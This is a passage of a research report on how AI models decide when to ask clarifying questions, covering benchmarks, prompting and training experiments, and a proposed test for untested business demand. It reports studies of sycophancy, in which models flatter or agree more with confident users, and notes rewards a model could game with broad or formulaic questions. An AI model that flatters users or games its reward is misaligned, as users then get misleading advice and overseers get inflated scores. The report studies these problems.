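The models could nearly always find the right figure once it was clear which one the user meant. Yet the chance to ask helped only GPT-5 in this group. GPT-4o asked questions in 99% of cases, averaging almost five per case. In 87% of its failures, it still gave no definite answer after the user had replied, but said something like "please specify the exact period". GPT-5 mini kept asking until it ran out of turns or ended on a question. It still got none of 50 right when it could ask open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones.

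Newer models did better but gained little from asking. In a sample of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% with search alone and 44% when it could also ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception, rising from 6% to 30%.

*FinInteract* attributes most of the failures to poor use of the replies, because the questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity (94% of the time for GPT-4o). That measure is lenient, since only 4% of GPT-4o's first questions made the right ambiguity their main point. Many questions bundled several details together, such as the company unit, the period and the accounting method. If a question combines three yes-or-no details, a "no" rules out only one of the eight possible combinations, so some of the replies may have contained little useful information. Two people with financial training, allowed one question each time, scored only 30% on a similar sample.

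In this test, GPT-4o's questions take up the user's time and lower its score, so telling a model like it to ask more often would probably do harm. Requiring GPT-5 to ask four questions before answering cut its score from 20.2% to 1.5%.

### What the tests take for granted

Every item in both tests is ambiguous. *RegretBench* deliberately leaves out questions with one dominant reading, such as what the footballer Neymar is known for, and its scoring treats the remaining readings as equally likely. With two or more readings, p is at most 0.5, so the test can't reward a model for going ahead when p is 0.95. *FinInteract* acknowledges that a model could succeed by assuming that something is always missing, and calls matched clear questions the most important addition.

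Testing only on requests that need a clarifying question can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose asking takes 1 minute, a wrong guess wastes 10, and one everyday request in twenty needs a clarifying question. Over 100 everyday requests, an assistant that always asks wastes 100 minutes, while one that never asks wastes 50. If all 100 requests need a clarifying question, the first still wastes 100 minutes, but the second wastes 1,000. Su and Cardie's test was better in this respect because it also included clear questions.

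*FinInteract* also counts the default reading as wrong, even though five annotators who saw only the question and the passage chose it 66% of the time. This is a fair test of whether a model can recover an unusual meaning, but it doesn't estimate how often assistants mislead analysts.

Simulated users are a larger problem, because they nearly always know what they want. Even RegretBench's vague and contradictory users have one fixed intention, which they express badly. None of them resembles the office worker who hasn't settled on a goal, or who changes their mind after hearing a good question. Real people can also get bored or answer carelessly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* says that its simulated users can't fully capture human behaviour and proposes checks with real people.

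RegretBench also deducts points when the user's reply is uncertain. This is reasonable when a better question would have got a clear answer, but an uncertain reply can also be informative. If a founder replies "I don't know, nobody has tried to book yet", the assistant has learned the most important fact in the conversation. A model trained on such a score could learn to ask about things users can easily answer, such as budgets and colour schemes.

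Both tests also assume that the user's goal is worth pursuing. A model earns a point for identifying the product the shopper had in mind, but none for noticing that the shopper doesn't need one. This is reasonable in a test of missing details, but a model could score perfectly and still fail to notice that demand is untested.

### A test for untested demand

To test whether assistants notice untested demand, researchers would need a simulated founder who doesn't know whether people want the product. The founder could truthfully describe their history, such as whom they have spoken to and whether anyone has paid. If the assistant asked whether customers wanted the product, the founder would say yes regardless of the truth. The assistant could learn more only by proposing a check, such as taking deposits for a week. A program would then use a hidden answer about the product's demand to generate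 the result of that check, with realistic errors.

The test would also need cases where a full plan is the right response. Otherwise an assistant that told everyone to "validate the idea first" would get top marks. The cases could all use the same request for a launch plan, with one sentence changed in each.

| What the founder adds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| "I haven't asked any dog owners yet." | Propose a test of demand before the full plan |
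| "I'm certain people will love it." | The same, since confidence isn't evidence |
| "Forty of the last hundred visitors paid a £5 deposit." | Write the plan |
| "I can build it this weekend for nothing." | Help build a small version and see who uses it |
| "It's an exercise for my business course." | Write the plan and state the assumption about demand |

The second case would catch models that respond to the founder's tone, and the last two would catch models that react to the words "launch plan" regardless of the stakes. The researchers should write several versions of each sentence so that a model can't do well by recognising one phrase.

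The test could score assistants in money, which avoids having to decide how many points a good question deserves. In the earlier example of a £50,000 product, the chance of demand was 0.2. Suppose convincing evidence raises it to 0.8 in the matched case. If founders follow the advice, three kinds of assistant would earn them these average amounts.

| Assistant | No evidence of demand | Good evidence of demand | Average |
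|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the plan | −£10,000 | £110,000 | £50,000 |
| Always proposes a test first | £17,000 | £104,000 | £60,500 |
| Tells the two cases apart | £17,000 | £110,000 | £63,500 |

An assistant can get 95% of the best possible average by always proposing a test, even if it can't tell the cases apart, so the researchers would have to report the two columns separately. They should also score each decision by its average value rather than by a single outcome, because sometimes a good test rejects a good product or a reckless launch succeeds.

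Graders should count a reply as proposing a test only if it names a result that would stop the project and postpones the expensive work until that result is known.

The hardest part is choosing the hidden answers. If the researchers invent them, models that share the researchers' idea of how often products fail will score higher. Using real projects, such as the Kickstarter campaigns that Csaszar and colleagues used, avoids this problem. But people who launch a campaign have usually prepared more than someone typing an idea into a chat window, so a test built on those campaigns would probably overstate how often there is demand for the ideas people bring to assistants.

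## Can a prompt make an assistant ask first?

The easiest part of an assistant to change is its prompt. A user can add a sentence to a request, and a developer can add one to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Telling a model to ask questions usually makes it ask more, as it did with most of the coding agents in Ambig-SWE, but many of the extra questions may be unnecessary.

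### A simulated user with a fixed list

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by counting the mistakes a model makes while working toward an answer. They gave a simulated user a short list of preferences, just enough to identify one reading of an ambiguous request. One example is a request about senior employees' performance. The list specifies how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, rank or joining date, and where the cut-off lies, all of which the request leaves open.

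If the model asks about a preference on the list, the simulated user reveals it. If the model asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to use its best judgement. If its answer conflicts with a preference, the simulated user points out the preference and the model tries again. The conversation ends when an answer fits the whole list, or after ten turns.

The fixed list stops the simulated user from making things up. The small model Phi-4 invented claims or requests in 11% of conversations when it played the user without this restriction, and in none with it.

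Dutta and colleagues count three kinds of mistake:

- An *incorrect assumption* is a preference that the simulated user has to point out because the model guessed wrong instead of asking.
- A *repeated question* concerns something the model has already asked about or the user has already settled.
- An *irrelevant question* concerns something that isn't on the list.

Irrelevant questions count for less early on, when the model has little to go on. If a request has I sensible readings and the simulated user has n preferences, of which r are already settled, each irrelevant question counts as

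1 ÷ I^(1 − r/n)

With four readings and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as a quarter of a mistake at the start, half a mistake once one preference is settled, and a whole mistake once both are. A conversation is *clean* if it contains no mistakes of any kind.

### What an instruction to clarify does

The requests came from three collections: AmbigQA (factual questions), Ambrosia (questions to turn into database queries), and nvBench 2.0 (requests for charts). Without guidance, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly tried to answer on the first turn. They made between 0.81 and 1.17 incorrect assumptions per conversation, depending on the model and collection, and asked almost no irrelevant questions. The models were allowed to ask questions on AmbigQA, where the prompt included a sample clarifying question and told them to state their assumptions.

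Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 that the requests would be ambiguous and that it should clarify everything and assume nothing. They also tested a refined prompt, described below. These are the averages per conversation on AmbigQA.

| Prompt | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
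| Clarify everything | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

The instruction to clarify everything prevented about two thirds of the incorrect assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversations, and fewer of them were clean. Some of the new questions only asked the user to confirm what they had just said, and others asked for ever finer detail on a point that was already settled.

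To write the refined prompt, Dutta and colleagues collected 600 conversations, half with no guidance and half with an instruction to clarify everything. An AI coding tool looked for recurring mistakes and revised the instructions to prevent them. The researchers repeated this with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the rules that appeared both times. Under the eight resulting rules, the model should, for example, follow clear conventions without asking, avoid assuming the most famous reading, accept each answer as final and put all its questions in one message.

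The improvement is probably real. When Dutta and colleagues ran the refined prompt five times, the share of clean conversations typically varied by about 3 percentage points, much less than the 7.7-point gain on AmbigQA. But the refined prompt tells the model that the requests are ambiguous, and the experiment used only ambiguous requests. It therefore can't show whether the prompt would make the model ask needless questions about clear ones.

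The refined prompt also isn't the best choice for every task, because one needless question spoils a clean conversation just as a wrong answer does. Compared with the refined prompt, the instruction to clarify everything prevented another 0.40 incorrect assumptions per conversation but took 2.1 more turns, so it is the better prompt when an incorrect assumption sets the user back by more than about five turns. In the earlier dog-walking example, where a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 1, it would save 4 minutes per conversation and add about 2 minutes of questions.

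Dutta and colleagues also give every reading of a question equal weight, which makes guessing look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Zhang and Choi (2023) found in *Clarify When Necessary* that GPT-3, without clarification, answered 22.7% of AmbigQA questions correctly when every reading counted equally, but 51.8% when the readings reflected what people had probably meant. A good clarifying question and its answer raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

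### Why the same instruction helped with charts

On nvBench 2.0, the blunt instruction did almost as well as the refined prompt. These are GPT-5.4's percentages of clean conversations.

| Prompt | AmbigQA | Ambrosia | nvBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Clarify everything | 24.6 | 17.4 | 29.6 |
| Refined prompt | 39.5 | 44.8 | 32.0 |

Dutta and colleagues point out that the ambiguity in a chart request is confined to a table of data, whereas a factual question can be about anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ambrosia's requests also concern tables, and the instruction halved the share of clean conversations there.

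One difference is that guessing worked worst on the charts, so asking could help more there. Each chart request left an average of 1.55 preferences open, compared with 1.26 on AmbigQA and 1.16 on Ambrosia. The chart prompt also listed the permitted chart types, the axes each type needs and the calculations available. A model can use that list to see which choices the user has left open. On the charts, the model repeated itself only 0.08 times per conversation. Running the test again without the list would show whether the list made the difference. If it did, an assistant that writes business plans might ask better questions when given a list of what such plans depend on.

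### Two ways to decide whether to ask

A prompt can also make the model decide, for each request, whether a question is worth asking. Dutta and colleagues tested two such strategies, both of which Zhang and Choi had tried on older models.

The first is *self-questioning*. Zhang and Choi showed the model a few sample requests, half of which needed clarification, then added the question "Is a follow-up question needed here?" after each new request. They treated a lower probability of "No" as a stronger reason to ask. In Dutta and colleagues' version, the model reasons in writing about whether to ask a question and what to ask.

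The other strategy measures how much imaginary users would disagree:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question several times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The assistant calculates the *entropy* of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, and asks the real user if it exceeds a threshold.

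If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

For example, suppose someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model's clarifying question is whether they mean awards won or nominations. If 80% of the imaginary users mean awards won and 20% mean nominations, the entropy is 0.50. A 60–40 split gives 0.67, and complete agreement gives 0. Dutta and colleagues used eight imaginary answers and a threshold of 0.5. With the formula's natural logarithms, the assistant would answer at once if seven of the eight agreed (0.38) and ask if only six did (0.56).

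Neither strategy helped GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, where 30.3% of conversations were clean with self-questioning and 29.6% with the entropy method. Self-questioning did help with charts, raising the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 26.0%. Using the same model to write the answers and play the users probably weakens the entropy method. If the model strongly favours the most famous reading, its simulated users will too, and their agreement will look like certainty.

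That weakness would be worse for untested demand. Suppose the clarifying question is whether dog owners in Leeds want the app. Eight imaginary founders would probably all say yes, so the entropy would be 0 and the assistant would write the launch plan without asking.

Other experiments with prompts also found modest gains. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, the better of two prompting methods lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's normalised regret from 0.75 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 matches the reference planner. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests models as interviewers who gather software requirements, found that prompting them to reason step by step made individual questions more effective but did not necessarily uncover more requirements.

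### A user who corrects every mistake

GPT-5.4's final accuracy on AmbigQA was 63.5% without guidance, 59.8% with the instruction to clarify everything and 64.7% with the refined prompt. The differences are small partly because the simulated user corrects every incorrect assumption. The model then has the missing preference and tries again, so a premature answer does little more than use up a turn.

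Real users miss mistakes even when they can check for them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people had a brief on screen throughout, and some of the assistant's replies broke one of its requirements. People accepted 39% of these faulty replies unchanged if the assistant had asked no questions, and 52% if it had asked some. The mistakes were comparatively easy to catch because the instructions told people to check each reply against the brief, whereas the founder in Leeds has no brief that shows whether owners will book.

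A rough calculation shows how this could change the ranking of the prompts. Suppose users miss incorrect assumptions at the same rates that people accepted faulty replies. Without guidance, 0.81 × 0.39 = 0.32 incorrect assumptions per conversation would go unnoticed. The blunt instruction would leave 0.28 × 0.52 = 0.15. The refined prompt would leave between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on how many conversations included a question, so it might be no better than no guidance. These figures are only illustrative because the two experiments used very different tasks. Still, they are a reason not to choose a prompt by its share of clean conversations alone.

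### Turning statements into questions

Users can also change how they phrase a request. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this by writing 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, from a plain claim to "I am convinced that...", and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

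GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while those to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the reply was. Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for a model to agree with.

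Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn the statements into questions. In the one-step version, the model restated the user's claim as a question and answered it in the same reply. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the claim as a question and another answered it without seeing the original. In their statistical model, where a lower score means less sycophancy, replies to unchanged statements scored 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, the one-step version lowered it to 0.16, and the two-step version lowered it to −0.55.

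The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study, therefore advises developers to add a rephrasing instruction to the system prompt. It advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. The founder, for example, would replace "I'm convinced dog owners will book strangers through an app" with "Will dog owners book strangers through an app?"

Rephrasing a statement as a question may not be enough if the question still reveals the user's preference. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often when the user added "right?" to a choice. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points over the neutral question. The two-step version may have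 worked better for Dubois and colleagues because the second model's input left out what the user believed.

These experiments measure agreement with the user, not early planning. None of the prompts asked for a plan, and "write me a launch plan" contains no opinion to rephrase. A model could also give a balanced answer about whether owners will book and still write the nine-month roadmap.

### A prompt for untested assumptions

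The following prompt is meant for requests where the user could spend a lot of money or time on a false belief. It makes the assistant look for core assumptions and propose a test before it plans.

> Before you write a plan, design or strategy for me, list up to five beliefs that would make it worthless if they were false. Next to each, write what evidence I have given you, without counting my confidence as evidence. Rank the beliefs that lack evidence by how much I would lose if I went ahead and they were false. If I can settle something from what I already know, such as my budget, ask me. Put all your questions in one message and treat my answers as final. For the highest-ranked belief that I can't settle by answering, propose the test that could show it is false using the least time and money, and say what result should make me stop. Wait for the result before you write the full plan.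 If the evidence is already good, or if going ahead would take less time and money than the test, write the plan now.

For the founder with £20,000 to spend on a dog-walking marketplace in Leeds, a good reply might contain a table like this invented one.

| Core assumption | Evidence so far | Loss if false | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners will book a stranger through an app | None | Most of the £20,000 | Offer walks in one postcode by text message for two weeks, with a £5 deposit |
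| An insurer will cover self-employed walkers | None | A delayed or cancelled launch | Telephone two insurers |
| Enough walkers will sign up | Four friends have agreed | Some of the marketing budget | Advertise for walkers once owners are booking |

The assistant should add a stopping rule, such as that the founder will drop the idea if fewer than five of the first two hundred owners who see the offer pay a deposit. The commission rate doesn't belong in the table, because the founder can change it later without abandoning the app. Step 1 needs the request for evidence because a ranking by consequence alone might start with a belief that is hardly in doubt, such as that people in Leeds will keep owning dogs.

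Researchers have tested only some parts of this prompt, and none on untested demand. The best evidence is for listing assumptions. In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) built a system that finds vague parts of a software requirement and prompts a model to state the hidden assumption and what could go wrong if it is false. In a human evaluation, about four fifths of the system's findings were right (precision 0.81), and it found nearly four fifths of the assumptions (recall 0.78). But the system also used a second, specially trained model and a human analyst, so a prompt alone might do worse. The assumptions it finds concern matters such as how fast "quickly" is, which a client can settle by answering. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) similarly has a model list its unstated design decisions alongside the code it writes.

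Models often don't volunteer such a list. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined code that models wrote to predict risks in child welfare, health care and employment. The method was valid only under certain assumptions, but just 2.4% of the suitable responses from an initial set of models named any of them, compared with 21.1% from a further set of frontier models. On the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one assumption in 29 of 30 responses, far more than the other models, so some newer models may need the instruction less.

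In Step 1, the model checks what evidence the user has supplied rather than whether the belief is true, because a model told to challenge false premises may also challenge many sound ones. Llama-3.1-8B did this in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. Checking whether the user has mentioned any deposits should be easier than judging whether the belief is true, but no experiment in this report compares the two instructions.

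The rules in step 3 about asking everything at once and accepting the answers come from the refined prompt. Dutta and colleagues tested all eight of its rules together, so it is unclear how much these two contribute.

The ranking, the proposed test and the wait before planning are untested in assistants. The case for the test comes from trials by Camuffo and colleagues, in which human founders learned over many sessions to set such tests themselves. An assistant might follow the prompt exactly and still propose a weak test, such as a survey of friends. Even if the test is good, the founder might reply "just give me the plan".

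The people who most need this prompt are also unlikely to type it, since anyone who does already suspects that the idea needs testing. A developer could reach more of them by putting it in a system prompt, but it would then also apply to requests about homework, hobby projects and businesses with years of sales. Step 5 is supposed to let those requests through, and the developer would need to check that it does before deploying the prompt.

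## Can training teach a model to establish the problem first?

A prompt helps only in the conversations that contain it, but training can change what a model does when nobody has told it to ask. In most attempts, a simulated user answers the model's question, the conversation continues, and training reinforces the question if the result is better. This avoids a weakness of single-reply ratings, which don't take the rest of the conversation into account.

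### Practising on invented people

An early example, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), used open-ended requests such as one for a pasta recipe. GPT-4 received a request and a description of an invented person, and wrote an ideal response for that person. A second model played the person. The model in training, Mistral 7B Instruct, received only the request and had to learn about the person by asking questions.

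For each pairing of a request and a person, the model held ten practice conversations with up to three questions each. The researchers kept the conversation that did most to raise the probability of the ideal response, as calculated by the original model:

score = log P(ideal response | request, conversation)

If the person is vegetarian, asking "Do you eat meat?" makes a vegetarian recipe much more probable, while asking about favourite colours doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the questions from the best conversations, then repeated the process with the improved model and new people. After two rounds, the fine-tuned model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of the test tasks.

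Training worked when it included both the questions and a response that the model itself had written after them. Two variations failed. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, since it had practised only asking. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses made the model invent details, presumably because those responses used facts about the person that the conversation had never revealed.

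The method cannot teach a model when a question is unnecessary, because every practice conversation apparently contained at least one question, even for requests like "What type of wine goes best with steak?"

### Letting the direct answer compete

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns*, Zhang and colleagues made direct answers compete with questions. They used short factual questions, many with several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each acceptable answer. The training then works as follows:

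1. The model writes six clarifying questions about a request, and another version of it answers the request directly.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
3. A model uses each reply to write a final answer for that user.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and it wins any tie.
5. Direct preference optimisation trains the model towards the higher-scoring responses.

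Suppose two simulated users make the ambiguous request for a cancellation policy, one meaning a policy for owners and the other a policy for walkers. Writing the owners' policy satisfies only one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which they mean scores 1 if the model then writes the right policy for each. If it writes the owners' policy whatever the reply, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie-break favours answering directly. Training therefore favours asking only if the model can use the reply, which GPT-4o often failed to do in *FinInteract*.

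The researchers also trained models that always ask a question, to compare ways of scoring those questions. The results below are F1 scores, which measure how well a model's answers match the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
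| Always asks, single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, scored by likelihood as in *STaR-GATE* | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, scored by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored by the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring by the final answers beat single-reply ratings by 4 to 6 points in all three models, so looking one exchange ahead produces better questions. But the models that could choose whether to ask lost much of this benefit, even though they asked about 56% to 61% of the time.

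They also chose poorly when to ask. The Llama 2 version's decisions agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same number of questions. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and its answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%). The training seems to have taught it more about which questions it could answer than about which were ambiguous.

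Some of the measured benefit of asking may also come from hints given by the simulated user, which had the right answer. Asking every time raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on *unambiguous* questions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer when nothing needs clarifying. They removed replies that stated the answer outright, but that wouldn't catch a reply that narrowed it down to a decade or a country. Someone who types a factual question normally can't give such hints.

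The scoring also gives every interpretation of a request equal weight, however rare, and apart from the tie rule it has no penalty for taking up the user's time. An assistant trained this way could learn to ask a clarifying question even when it should be 95% sure what the user means.

Jo and colleagues describe *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) as one of several methods that score a reply by the reward it leads to over several later turns, with a language model playing the user. This should help when a mistake only becomes apparent later. Suppose the dog-walking business owner gets a launch plan and spends three turns correcting the commission, the roadmap and the marketing. A rater who saw only the plan might have rated it highly, but a score for the whole conversation would take the corrections into account. The longer the simulation runs, though, the more the reward depends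 on whether the simulated user behaves like a person.

### Asking for what the user didn't think to say

Professionals often leave out requirements that are obvious to them. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw these out. They used DOLOMITES, a collection of writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields. Each task has an objective, input facts, a recommended procedure and a specification of the finished document. The researchers hid the procedure and the specification.

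The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could ask up to five questions. A simulated user answered from the hidden text and listed the sentences it had relied on. A question earned 1 point if that list contained at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues chose this reward because it is hard to tell from a 500-word document's score which question helped, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare.

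After the questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and an AI judge checked it against the hidden specification. The scores are the share of requirements met.

| Who asked the questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on invented conversations | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented conversations | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, trained on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
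| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.65 |

Training by imitation made both models slightly worse, although fine-tuning on incomplete maths problems had worked well in an earlier experiment. A model can detect a deleted premise from the maths problem itself, but it can't tell from a request for a lesson plan that the school also wants pop-up quizzes.

Three annotators also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. But their instructions were to favour questions that spark new ideas over those that clarify surface details, and these aren't quite the same as the questions a busy user would welcome.

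For a maths plan for six- and seven-year-olds, the trained model asked how to "build on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods". The simulated teacher could answer this from the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might reply that this was what they wanted the assistant to work out. The reward encourages such questions because a broad question has many chances to touch on a hidden sentence, and touching on one is enough to earn the full point. As written, the formula also gives two points for asking for the same sentence twice.

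### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

Deciding *when* to ask remained the weak point. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) used disagreement between models as a sign that a request needs clarification. A request is probably clear if five different models give much the same answer, and may be missing something if their answers differ.

The system groups the five answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that some prompting methods also use. It flags a request if the entropy is above 0.45. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50, so one dissenting model is enough. A separate model judges whether the request lacks anything essential, and if the two results conflict, a third judgement decides. They conflicted for 52% of the training examples, which suggests that disagreement between models is only a rough guide to whether a request is missing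 something.

For requests that need clarification, the system writes three possible questions, each with a simulated reply, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Suppose someone types "Recommend some coffee shops" and the answers split two, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.05. If asking for the city brings all five into agreement, the entropy falls to 0, a gain of 1.05. If asking about the user's favourite coffee leaves a three-to-two split, the entropy falls only to 0.67, a gain of 0.38, so the system keeps the question about the city.

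This process happens before training and takes up to 25 model calls per request. Yang and colleagues used it to create about 10,000 examples, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model makes its decision on its own, in one step.

The results below show how often each model correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question. ClariLM is an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples. The second column is the score a model would get by asking every time, which equals the share of requests that need clarification.

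| Test | Always ask | Llama 3.1 8B before training | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the data. On IN3, however, it was right on one fewer request than a model that always asks. On CLAMBER, the fairest of the three tests because half of its requests are clear, CLAIM was still wrong about a third of the time. An AI judge found that when a question was needed, CLAIM asked about the right detail in 57% to 64% of cases.

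Using several models does reduce the false agreement that weakens the entropy-based prompting method. On IN3, repeated answers from one model flagged 34% of requests as unclear, while answers from five models flagged 73%. The true figure was 88%. (On ClariLM-test the five models flagged too many, 78% when 62% needed a question.)

But different models can miss the same problem. If asked for a launch plan for a dog-walking app, all five would probably write one, and the plans might be much alike, as the strategic advice was in the test by Romasanta and colleagues. Their agreement would then count as evidence that the request was clear, even though it showed only that the models had made the same assumption. The separate judge might flag a missing budget, but no step in the method checks whether demand has been tested.

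Training can also teach models alternatives to asking a clarifying question. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to give several interpretations in a single response, each with its own answer.

### How large is the gap between models and people?

Unlike these experiments, *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained model with a person doing the same job. Its authors list Stanford University as their affiliation, though press coverage has called it an MIT study. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole situation. Here the assistant sees the conversation but not what the user wants.

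Each test starts from a complete task, such as buying a particular toy excavator. A model rewrites the task as a request that is vague ("I need something to keep him busy"), moderately specific or specific. The assistant then questions a simulated user for up to 15 turns and decides when it has enough information. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 possible tasks, one of which is right. The assistant succeeds if the right task is ranked first when it stops asking, so random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

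The simulated user is less rigid than most. After every exchange, another model updates what the user wants, moving it towards the target only as far as the conversation justifies. For example, the user who wanted to keep him busy might realise that he loves diggers once the assistant mentions vehicles.

Dai and colleagues tested 14 models with their reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. These are the average success rates.

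| First message | Shopping | Professional documents | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Moderate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Specific | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

On document and command-line tasks, the models did well when the user supplied most of the details up front and badly when the models had to find out most of them. On shopping tasks they did badly throughout, probably because the 14 wrong options were real products from the same search results.

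The standing instructions told every model to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, but GPT-5.4 typically chose a product after one or two turns when the request was vague. It took 10 to 12 turns in a smaller test with specific requests, so how soon it chooses depends on the set-up. Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but still identified the right product only 16% of the time.

Fifty people then took the assistant's role, each questioning the simulated user about one of five products. They identified the right product 48% of the time. Dai and colleagues compared this with the models' 22% to 32%, but the models' figures come from vague requests, while the people received specific ones. On the same five products, the best model scored 37% and a typical one about 26%. With so few sessions, the people's lead over the best model could easily be chance, though their lead over a typical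 model is more convincing.

The ranking of people and models also depends on which score is used. A second measure rewards placing the right product near the top and deducts a little for each turn. On that measure people averaged 0.64, below all 14 models, which scored between 0.70 and 1.10. Perhaps people scored lower because few of them took the trouble to put the other fourteen products in a sensible order.

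The best evidence that people asked better questions than the models is that the models guessed the product more often when they read the people's conversations instead of their own. Their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%.

Dai and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3.5-9B this skill using the shopping task. In one version, they trained the model to imitate 500 conversations, each the best of five attempts. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded it based on how highly the right product ranked when the model stopped asking questions, and penalized it for using all 15 turns.

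| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product, vague requests | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Right product, the five that people tried | 26.6% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Confident and wrong, vague requests | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Unsure and wrong, vague requests | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's results on vague requests. It made almost no difference on the five products that people also tried, where the trained model remained 20 points behind the people.

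The change in confidence may matter more than the change in accuracy. Before training, the model was right in 17% of the cases where it was confident (11.0 out of 64.0), compared with 47% after reinforcement learning (16.9 out of 35.7). A model can better decide when to ask if its confidence is a reliable sign that it is right. The researchers trained only this model on one task, so it is unknown whether larger models, or models that reason before replying, would improve in the same way.

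### What if there is no goal to recover?

Even for the user who discovers that he loves diggers, the researchers chose the goal, an excavator, in advance. Jo and colleagues object that nearly all this work treats the user's goal as fixed and has the assistant recover it. People often form their goals as they work, by sketching, comparing and changing their minds. Training an assistant to recover a goal doesn't reward it for helping someone form one.

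The office worker who likes dogs and has thought about selling an app illustrates the three failures that Jo and colleagues describe. Writing him a launch plan would be *premature execution*, because he hasn't decided whether he wants a company. If he is delighted with the plan but realises a month later that he wanted to spend less time at a screen, that is *false satisfaction*. *Anchoring* occurs when an early suggestion limits what a person goes on to think of. After reading about an app, he may compare it only with other apps and never consider working at a kennels.

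They suggest ways to measure each failure. For premature execution, they add up over the conversation

how firmly the assistant commits × (1 − how clear the user is) × the revision this causes

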